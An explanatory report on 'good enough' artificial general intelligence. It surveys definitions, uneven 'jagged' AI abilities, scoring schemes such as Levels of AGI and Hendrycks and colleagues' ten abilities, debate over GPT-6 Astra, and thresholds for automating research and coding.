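# "Good enough" artificial general intelligence: automating research, programming and games without full human-level generality

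## The idea and the words it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system with abilities as broad as a person's, although researchers disagree about which abilities count and which person sets the standard. "Good enough" AGI is a looser term, with no agreed technical meaning, for a partly general system that can do most of the work in a field such as programming or scientific research, and can perhaps learn games it has never seen before, but lacks abilities that nearly every adult has. Such a system might write and test a large program overnight and still be useless at learning the routines of an unfamiliar office. Some demanding intellectual work may not need the full range of human abilities, in which case machines could take over that work before anyone builds a machine that matches people at everything.

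### Narrow and general systems

Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the usual example of narrow AI. Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues (2011) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that it could not readily apply its skill to other kinds of problems without substantial reprogramming. They say the same about Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Moving Watson into health care or a call centre would have required engineers to rewrite much of it and people to score new data by hand.

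A large language model is the standard contrast. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word, which looks like a task as specialised as chess. But good prediction requires grammar and considerable knowledge about the world, and the resulting system can translate, summarise, write programs and answer questions on subjects it wasn't separately trained for. On these grounds, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google maintains that AGI arrived with the early language models. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports this view and distinguishes the breadth of a system's abilities from their level, which people in the debate often conflate. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

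Not everyone accepts that breadth of this kind is enough. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, only does things he could do himself, but faster, and lacks a creative spark. Bach objects to how much material the system needs to learn from, while Goertzel objects to its lack of originality, and a system could fix either problem without fixing the other.

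Goertzel did more than anyone to spread the term, and he tells its history in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which he expected to cause trouble, so he asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg proposed "artificial general intelligence". The existing term, "strong AI", implied that systems like Deep Blue were "weak AI", which seemed a needless insult to their makers, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines can have minds. The new term also implied a criticism of the field. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls researchers who felt that colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines while they taught computers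 single games. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard the term as a slur on everybody else's work, and notes that much of the supposedly narrow research on games later proved useful.

Some years after the book, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had used the same words in 1997. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, was writing about arms races and gave a practical definition. The systems would rival the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious or have any other competence "not strictly relevant to their application". The earliest known definition of AGI therefore allowed for gaps in ability that did not matter to the job. However, Gubrud's long list of jobs ranged from managing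 a mine to planning a battle, and a machine that could do all of them would have few gaps left.

Adams and colleagues set the more demanding goal of human-level performance across the full breadth of cognitive abilities. Full human-level generality means meeting that goal with no important gaps. Partial generality means competence across many varied tasks, but with gaps that an ordinary person does not have. Deep Blue had neither kind of generality because it could only play chess.

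### Models, agents and harnesses

This report uses three terms to describe AI systems, because an ability may belong to one part of a system and not to another. The first is the *model*, the trained network that takes in text, and often images, and returns an output. On its own it cannot open a file or run a program.

An *agent* is a model that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions with tools. Suppose the goal is to repair a faulty program. The surrounding software gives the model a description of the fault and a list of tools. The model produces a request, for example to run the program's tests. The software runs the tests and adds the results to the model's next input. The model then produces another request, and the loop continues until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

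That surrounding software, the *harness*, determines what information the model receives, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Willison (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, on what the model's input has to contain: an explanation of the task, worked examples, relevant data, tools, and the state and history of the work, which the harness has to condense as it grows. The state and history matter for missing abilities because a model that retains nothing between sessions may still appear to remember if the harness includes notes from earlier sessions in its input.

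*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurements of the model from measurements of the whole system with its tools. The same distinction applies to people, who also score better with a calculator and a search engine than without them. Much public disagreement about AI seems to come from people judging different systems. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy describes one group who judge AI by a free chatbot's silly mistakes and another who use the newest models inside capable harnesses.

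### Jaggedness

Whichever object one measures, its abilities are uneven in ways that people find hard to predict, which is commonly called jaggedness. *Phrase*, a note by O'Toole (2026) to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the word's history. On 25 July 2024 Karpathy published a post titled "Jagged Intelligence", about language models that solve complex mathematical problems but fail at very simple ones. In his example, a model answered wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, replied that he and his co-authors had written of a "jagged frontier" the year before. Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

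The earlier work was *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues, a field experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reports that AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The frontier is the boundary between what AI can and cannot do, and it is jagged because tasks that seem equally difficult fall on opposite sides.

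*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) gives a more recent case. The researchers asked three leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) for a web application for practising three chess endings, each with a checkmate available in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of valid code for a board with draggable pieces, which a novice programmer might find difficult, but most often they filled the board with impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn to move and Black was already in check, which the rules forbid. The program had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the error, but the agent did not use it for that purpose. A novice would at least have tested whether the exercises worked. This is an illustration, not a measurement, and Mineault and colleagues expected that later models might get this task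 right. They claim that nobody could easily have predicted the failure.

People who are good at one task are often good at similar ones. An employer who sees a candidate prove a difficult theorem can reasonably assume that the candidate can also compare two decimals. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* finds that this inference breaks down for current AI. A system that does well on average can still fail unexpectedly. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) trained neural networks on an artificial task whose structure was fully known. The networks' error on ordinary inputs was less than a thirtieth of the paper's threshold for success, but on specially constructed inputs they misplaced up to a quarter of the probability in their predictions.

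### An invented profile

Morris and colleagues propose a way to put jaggedness into numbers. For each task, take the model's score, subtract the human average, and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. The result, *z*, says how far above or below people the model stands. A cap, for example at 3 in either direction, stops one freakishly good or bad result from swamping the others. The jaggedness index, *J*, is then the standard deviation of the model's *z* values:

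*z* = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

*J* = √(average of (*z* − mean *z*)²)

In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, giving a *J* of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, and *J* fell to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method. *J* also doesn't measure quality, since a system equally bad at everything would have a *J* of zero.

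With this method, we can draw the kind of system meant by "good enough" AGI. The numbers below are invented, with ordinary adults as the baseline.

| Ability | *z* |
|---|---|
| Programming | +3 |
| Proving theorems | +3 |
| Summarising a long report | +1 |
| Learning an unfamiliar computer game | 0 |
| Learning a new job over a month | −3 |

The mean is +0.8, well above the human average, and *J* is about 2.2. If the examiner leaves out the last row, the mean rises to 1.75 and *J* drops to 1.3. The same system now looks stronger and smoother, so any verdict on such a machine depends heavily on which abilities the test includes.

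The missing ability is what researchers call continual or lifelong learning, and several of them regard it as a real gap. A new employee, for example, learns which documents are out of date, whom to ask about what, and which mistakes not to repeat, and works better by the end of the month than at the start. Mineault and colleagues include continual learning among the functions that current training data capture poorly, and the essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists it as one of six obstacles.

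The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence* treats generality as a matter of degree, from fixed responses up to flexible learning, and this fits the invented system better than a strict definition does. A commenter on the online essay *AGI is Here* defines AGI as the opposite of narrow AI, with no exceptions, so a machine that does three important things well would count as narrow. People would fail that test too. Goertzel observes that no real intelligence is totally general, and Morris and colleagues use averages over many people as their baseline because no one person is good at everything. The commenter's objection still has some force. *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* asks whether a machine with every specific ability AGI promises could still lack "generality". Learning a new job is hard to place on a list of specific abilities because it is an ability to acquire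 more of them. Lacking it is a bigger gap than lacking French, because the machine also lacks an indefinite number of skills that nobody has yet written down.

Whether a system is good enough depends on what it is needed for. The gap in the last row might matter very little to a company that sends out complete written specifications and wants tested code in return, but it would be disabling for a hospital that needs a ward manager. A two-year software project lies somewhere in between, because much of what its programmers know about it isn't written down, and whether a harness full of notes can replace that knowledge is an empirical question. A usable threshold has to name the field, the share of the work and the people who remain to cover the gaps. Proposals that do this include "adequacy", from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and the "automated coder", from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting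 group.

People who use the phrase loosely skip this step. Kennesaw State University's *Artificial “Good Enough” Intelligence (AGEI) Is Almost Here!* (2025) borrows the idea from purchasing. It argues that companies often buy the slower data platform because it is cheaper and meets their needs, and that they may choose AI over better human workers for the same reason. The investor Phin Barnes instead expects a market of many partial solutions, none of them really AGI, in *After automation*. Mollick's label "Jagged AGI", which Willison (2025) quotes, is closer to the invented profile. It describes models that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that finding where they fail often takes a human expert.

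### Why research, programming and games belong together

A person can do all programming, play most computer games and do a large part of research at a computer, so automating these activities doesn't require robots that can handle laundry and doorknobs. Mitchell notes in Scientific American that common definitions of AGI have also shifted away from the physical world, towards whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

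The three fields also provide feedback. A program passes or fails its tests, a game returns a score, and software can check every step of a suitably written proof. Developers can train a model automatically on such tasks by rewarding successful attempts. Mineault and colleagues argue that progress is concentrated where training data and measures of success are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce, and Morris and colleagues suggest that training on checkable rewards may itself increase jaggedness. If they are right, models should be strongest in programming and mathematics, and success there is weak evidence about abilities that are harder to score.

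The fields differ in what the feedback covers. In a game, the score usually determines what counts as success. Tests of a program cover only what somebody thought to test, and the chess application shows that an available check can go unused. Research has the widest gap between what software can check and what matters. A laboratory experiment may take months, and no test can show whether the question was worth asking. Hardly anybody needs the result of a game, but games can test how well a system learns something new, because a designer can invent one that no model has seen in training. A famous old game such as chess is of little use for this, as Deep Blue demonstrated.

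## What full human-level generality would require

To say that a machine matches people with no important gaps, we have to specify which people and which abilities. The best-known standards differ on both, so a system can pass one and fail another. Saying that a system "falls short of AGI" means little unless the speaker names the standard.

### Levels and percentiles

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which grades a system separately on performance and breadth. The performance scale runs from level 0, for software without any AI, to level 5.

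| Level | Performance compared with people |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Levels 2 and above compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system is Competent at English prose if it writes at least as well as half of the people who are fluent and literate in English. On the breadth scale, a system is either narrow, meaning it does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, or general, meaning it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Deep Blue is therefore narrow, even though it rates very highly on performance.

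A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could still fail at a minority of tasks that nearly every adult manages. Even that label therefore doesn't guarantee full human-level generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the scheme placed the leading language models at Emerging AGI and that no public system had reached Competent AGI. That judgement rests on sources from 2025 or earlier.

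*Levels of AGI* did not include a test. Calculating a percentile requires choosing tasks and giving them to a sample of people. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, again with Legg as an author. Fortune (2026) reports that the paper lists ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, attention and social cognition, and proposes testing AI systems on all ten.

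### Ten abilities and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives its own list of the abilities an AGI would need and scores AI models on them. It defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and capable in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists built it by giving people many tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on several others, those tests probably draw on a shared ability. A century of this work produced a hierarchy in which each broad ability contains several narrower ones.

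Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total and divided into narrower abilities. They leave out physical skills. For on-the-spot reasoning, they give four points to induction, two to deduction, two to working out what other people know or believe, and one each to planning and adaptation. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored seven out of ten, with half marks for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest. One test of adaptation is a card-sorting exercise in which the person has to infer the rule after learning only whether each choice was right.

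| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

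The weakest ability is long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero. In the tests, a system must, for example, recall the name of a person it met yesterday or lay out a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Both models also lost four points on retrieval, a separate ability that concerns knowledge from training, because they often make things up. Storage, retrieval and working memory together account for 22 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked.

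The list includes neither programming nor research. A system also gets no extra credit for being better than a well-educated adult, so GPT-5's ten for mathematics covers arithmetic through calculus and does not measure the ability to prove new theorems. The hypothetical system described earlier would get no credit for programming far better than ordinary people. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the score this way to measure human-level AI, and they say it does not directly predict automation. They also say that "recursive AI", their name for a system that carries out all AI research and development without human input, could arrive before or after AGI.

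The total is inexact because people grade the systems by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may arrive at different totals. Many people with degrees would not score 100%, since that would require mastery of everything on the list. The theory itself may not apply to machines. Its categories of ability come from correlations between people's test scores, and a test that isolates memory in a person may measure something else in a machine trained on the test's textbook. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions, which helps to catch memorised answers but can't show that human abilities are the right categories for describing a machine.

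The scores are also old. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no published score for any model released this year. Newer models would probably score differently in some areas. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games, for instance, make it doubtful that the newest models would still score zero for adaptation.

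Whether the memory score is still zero depends partly on what the examiner tests. A harness that saves notes can supply a name the model was given the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strong ability compensates for a weak one. They argue that giving a model ever longer inputs is expensive, overloads its attention and fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. An employer may not care how the system remembers, but the method matters if the notes are incomplete, because the model has no other record to use.

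### Two systems that both score 90%

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term memory storage, and would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. A system with zero for auditory processing and full marks for everything else would also score 90%, so the total doesn't show which ability is missing.

Suppose each system spends three months studying why a battery material degrades. In the first week, it discovers that one instrument reads slightly high whenever the laboratory is warm. In the ninth week, a surprising result turns up on a hot day. System A remembers the fault and corrects for it. System B knows about the fault only if somebody, or the system itself, thought it worth writing down in the first week, and if the harness then supplies the right note out of thousands. System A can't hear the weekly meeting, but cheap software can give it a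 transcript, which is the kind of help deaf scientists already use.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, supplies notation that makes the difference exact. Let μ describe how often each kind of task comes up, and let Π be the system's score on a task, within a fixed budget of time and computing. Two measures follow:

*Average score* = the mean of Π over tasks drawn from μ

*Tail score* = the highest score that the system reaches on at least a share 1 − δ of those tasks

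Suppose that 2% of the tasks in the battery study require hearing and 30% require remembering something from an earlier week. A system scores 1 on a task if it has the necessary abilities and 0 if it doesn't. System A, which lacks only hearing, then averages 0.98, and System B, which lacks only this kind of memory, averages 0.70. Setting δ at 0.05, so that a system may fail on one task in twenty, gives System A a tail score of 1 and System B a tail score of 0. These percentages are invented, but the tail scores stay the same as long as the share of tasks requiring memory is above δ and the share requiring hearing is below it.

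Whether a system has "no important gap" depends on its weakest abilities. An average can hide these because high scores on some tasks offset very low scores on others. The sum that Hendrycks and colleagues use has the same flaw, even though they compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. For this reason, they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

Majumdar goes further and argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ in education, culture and tools. He considers any claim of AGI undefined until somebody specifies the tasks, the measure and the budget. This demand is reasonable, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely meet it by using a well-educated adult as the standard and listing the tests, though it remains open whether they chose the right tests.

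### A standard set by the best experts

Most well-educated adults couldn't do research, so matching them is not a demanding standard for it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, describe a much stricter standard called "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI. A TED-AI matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. Given enough computing power, it could automate almost all remote work. They credit the idea to Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed it in 2024, and say the AI Futures Project later adopted it. Language models drafted most of the review's prose and the RAND team checked it, so Greenblatt's own account is more authoritative on the details.

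Sarma and colleagues contrast TED-AI with "high-level machine intelligence", a term common in surveys of experts. In one version, that term means carrying out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. TED-AI is a much higher standard. No human meets it, because nobody is at once among the world's best tax lawyers, topologists and screenwriters.

Good enough AGI for research has to far exceed the well-educated adult in the skills that research uses, but it can fall below that adult in hearing, speed or anything else that a tool or a colleague can supply. A system that scores 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale might not be able to do any original research. A TED-AI system certainly could, but it would also have many abilities that a research laboratory doesn't need.

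### Are people general?

All of these standards treat human beings as the model of generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that this is a mistake. They say evolution made people very good at what survival in the physical world required and left them poor at much else. Walking across a crowded room feels easy to people and chess feels hard, but chess is far easier for computers. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, yet it isn't difficult to write a program that beats him. On their account, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it, and people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

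Their other main argument rests on the mathematical "no free lunch" theorem. Averaged over every possible problem, no learning method does better than any other, so a method can only do well by suiting some class of problems. Goldfeder and colleagues add that if a system with a finite supply of energy tries to learn an unlimited number of tasks, the energy available for each one approaches zero. They conclude that true generality is impossible and that specialists will usually beat generalists at any given job, as they often do in nature and in markets.

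They then argue that a definition of AGI should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject most existing definitions on those grounds. They call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it presents human cognition as general, and *Levels of AGI* infeasible because it requires high performance across too wide a range of tasks. They reject OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because the list of tasks to check keeps growing. This sorting is partly careless, since their table also attributes OpenAI's definition to *Levels of AGI* and calls it inconsistent there.

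Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), an intelligence that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do and acquire useful skills they lack. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns a new task. They expect this goal to favour systems that learn without human labels and build internal models of how the world works.

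Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had already objected in 2025 that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk made the same objection. A universally intelligent system would act well in every environment that a computer could simulate, which nobody claims people do. General intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, is the capacity to learn any computable task given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains have that capacity and are "in fact extremely general". On this view, Carlsen's weakness against a computer doesn't count against human generality, because his brain learned a game that evolution had never prepared it for.

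Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain with unlimited memory could compute anything, which they doubt, real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides rely too much on the set of all possible tasks. Nearly all of these tasks are patternless tables of inputs and outputs that nobody would want to compute, so failing at them isn't a meaningful gap. Hassabis's test is similarly too easy, because a cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, and could run a learning program while it did so. Neither argument has much bearing on what a machine lacks compared with people. If Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the word "general" with "human-like" throughout, their profile of GPT-5 would be just as informative. Goldfeder and colleagues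 anticipate that the dispute may look merely verbal. They answer that words matter when they set the goal of a whole field, since copying people is too modest an aim. That is a sensible point about goals, but it doesn't affect the measurements.

Their argument partly supports the case for good enough AGI, because it implies that machines, like people, can be useful without being general in the strict sense. But SAI is no easier to reach, since it requires learning new things quickly, and GPT-5 scored zero on lasting learning. SAI also replaces "general" with "important", and somebody still has to decide which tasks are important before measuring how fast a system learns them. Some of the strongest recent results in mathematics, computer use and unfamiliar games all belong to one general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, which counts against the claim that specialized systems do better.

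### GPT-6 Astra against the published tests

After several industry leaders declared that AGI had arrived with Astra, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model with the tests that researchers have proposed. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, notes that no test is generally accepted. The tests it considers range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, to driverless cars and recent benchmarks for agents.

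Only the ARC-AGI-3 result resembles a clear pass. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The benchmark's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says the benchmark measures "a very specific part of AGI" and doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI.

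OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Its scores were lower on Agents' Last Exam (59.3%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9%) and AutomationBench (41.4%). These results show that Astra's performance is uneven, but nobody has set a score on any of these tests at which a system becomes AGI.

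Several older proposals define success more clearly but lack direct evidence. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, AGI Society has only results from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which a model without a robot body can't attempt. The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set the most explicit threshold. They listed ten very different tasks, and success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited this list in reply to the claims about Astra.

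The society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. Within days of the claims about AGI, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped put it into a form that software could check. When the society published its comparison on 10 September, independent mathematicians still had to examine the result. Even if the proof is correct, the discovery belongs in the internal model's profile.

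*¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, from the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, reports the society's overall conclusion that the published evidence doesn't yet show that Astra is AGI. The site points out that a missing test is different from a demonstrated inability, so the conclusion leaves open how Astra would do on tests it hasn't taken. The research firm Forrester was more generous, classing Astra as an early form of competent AGI based on its learning, its collaboration and its ability to build tools. But Forrester's analysts accept that Astra needs close supervision, that its collaboration is unreliable, and that the learning they observed stays within a single session. Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of memory storage require only that a system remember what it learned on Monday for the rest of the week, as a well-educated adult does.

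## How a threshold for good enough can be defined

The choice of definition matters more the sooner someone expects powerful AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. She writes in the blog Planned Obsolescence that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their forecasts by changing what they mean by it. For research and programming, most proposals rely on one of three measurements: how much of the work AI systems can do, how far output would fall if the people left, or how much AI speeds up the work.

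### By the work covered

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a threshold called PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). PASTA is AI that could take over essentially "all of the human activities" needed to speed up scientific and technological progress. Karnofsky wanted to avoid the arguments over AGI. He thought "something narrower" would be enough to transform the world.

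PASTA could be a single system, but Karnofsky expects several. Different AIs would learn different roles, such as writing papers or criticising blueprints, partly from records of people doing these jobs well, and manager AIs would divide the work among them. Other AIs would act as judges. One might learn to recognise original papers by studying which older papers became influential, and another might learn to find errors. Their assessments would help train the AIs that write papers. Companies might build these systems for separate commercial reasons, until some set of them could do everything in science and technology that used to require a person.

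Each system in such a collection can have large gaps, as long as the systems together cover everything that matters to science. Karnofsky also expects some of them to acquire generic abilities, such as brainstorming or learning a subject from a textbook. PASTA is narrower than full human-level generality only because it leaves out abilities that science doesn't need, and there may be fewer of those than the word "narrower" suggests.

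The definition doesn't specify the size of the speed-up, so it covers a world that automated all of its research and advanced 5% faster as well as one that advanced a hundred times faster. Karnofsky expects something closer to the hundredfold speed-up, because human minds are scarce and their number grows slowly, whereas AI systems could copy themselves, run at higher speeds and design better successors. But science has already automated a lot of its work without explosive growth. Computers took over calculations, drawings and simulations that once required many assistants, and an astronomer from 1900 might conclude that machines already do most of her job. If going from 90% to 99% automation takes years, as earlier steps did, growth may stay close to its usual rate. Karnofsky's feedback loop depends on people no longer being the scarce input, so it might not start if AI does most of the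 research but not all of it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers only AI research and defines two levels of automation. An automated coder "can fully automate an AGI project's coding work, replacing the project's entire coding staff". A superhuman AI researcher "can fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete". Only the superhuman AI researcher needs research taste, the forecasters' term for skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

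For use in the model, the forecasters turned both definitions into comparisons. An AI qualifies as an automated coder if a present-day company that removed all its human coders and gave the AI 5% of its computing would code as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. This condition is weaker than the headline suggests, because human coders and AI together may be much faster than either alone. A company could therefore have an automated coder and still slow down a lot by dismissing its programmers. The superhuman AI researcher must show as much research taste as a staff in which every researcher was as good as the best one.

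The same forecasters had previously used a far more demanding milestone, the "superhuman coder", in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, written for a scenario they published in 2025. It required a company to be able to run thirty times as many agents as it had research engineers, each working thirty times as fast as its best engineer, again on 5% of its computing. For a company with 200 engineers, that means 6,000 agents doing the work of 180,000 engineers as fast as its best one, if the agents didn't interfere with each other. Two of the forecasters expected the first such system to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but the definition didn't require it. All of these milestones are about "automating coding", so readers learn little from a headline that gives a date for it without the definition.

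A threshold is useful in advance only if something measurable now indicates how close it is. The AI Futures Project mainly uses a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks the system completes at a given success rate. The forecasters then have to guess what time horizon an automated coder would need. In a reply to a reader on the project's blog, Eli Lifland gave his median as 125 years at 80% success, while his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's was one year. They use the same model and data, so the large difference suggests that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

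Cotra gives a reason why the conversion may not exist. A project that takes several person-years nearly always breaks down into smaller pieces, whereas debugging one failing test can't sensibly be split among several people because each step depends on the last. She suggests in Planned Obsolescence that many long software projects may just be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the work, and a requirement of 125 years would mean little. She doubts this will fully work. Teams benefit when everyone understands the whole project in ways that written tickets don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months.

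The choice greatly affects forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's model because one parameter, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Testing AI directly on work tasks may not show whether it can do the whole job. OpenAI's GDPval is a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, built with the help of hundreds of experts. *how close is ai to taking my job* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark was released, and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better still. Yet the economic effects of AI remained muted, and Epoch AI concludes that the benchmark doesn't fully reflect the jobs. Benchmark tasks come with their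 instructions and files already assembled, but in many jobs gathering these is a good part of the work.

Measuring the share of work an AI does also requires deciding which work to count. Suppose that a research group spends 60% of its hours writing code, 20% reading and 20% deciding what to try next, and an AI takes over the coding. Based on how the group used to spend its hours, the AI does 60% of the work. But the staff now spend the freed hours checking the AI's code and planning more experiments, so a survey of their current work would find many tasks that the AI doesn't do. Both ways of counting are valid, and Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research its Claude models lead, requires choosing one such method.

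A developer who wants to pass can exploit this freedom by listing the tasks its model does well, or by labelling the remaining work "research" instead of "coding". Still, a threshold based on work covered lets outsiders test parts of it before anyone depends on the system. It also makes the allowed gaps explicit. For example, an automated coder needs no research taste, and a superhuman AI researcher needs only the skills that AI research requires.

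### By what happens when people leave

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra bases her three milestones on how much a sector would produce if its people suddenly stopped working and only the machines were left, rather than on lists of tasks. No major sector would yet produce anything. Modern farms have tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters, but if people stopped farming tomorrow, the machines would sit idle and everyone would starve, just as they would have in the year 1000.

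*Adequacy* is the point at which AIs can first make some progress in the sector without people, even if very slowly. *Parity* comes when removing all the AIs would slow the sector more than removing all the people would. *Supremacy* comes when removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached supremacy, since a person paired with a chess program can match an unaided program only by deferring to it on every move, in which case the person adds only cost.

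Adequacy depends only on what happens without people, not on how much machines contribute while people are there. Cotra thinks farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machines, but would fall by 100% without people. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

Invented figures for an AI company's research show how the milestones follow one another. The company's normal output, with people and AIs working together, is 100 at each stage.

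| Milestone | Output without people | Output without AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 2 | 40 |
| Parity | 45 | 40 |
| "Full automation" | 80 | 15 |
| Supremacy | 104 | not needed |

In the first row, the company would lose 98 points without its researchers and 60 without its AIs. The AIs are adequate, but the people matter much more. In the second row, the company would lose 55 points without people and 60 without AIs, so it has just passed parity. Losing the people would still reduce output by more than half because they are better at many important parts of the work. In the last row, people hinder the work, and the company would gain 4 points if they stopped working.

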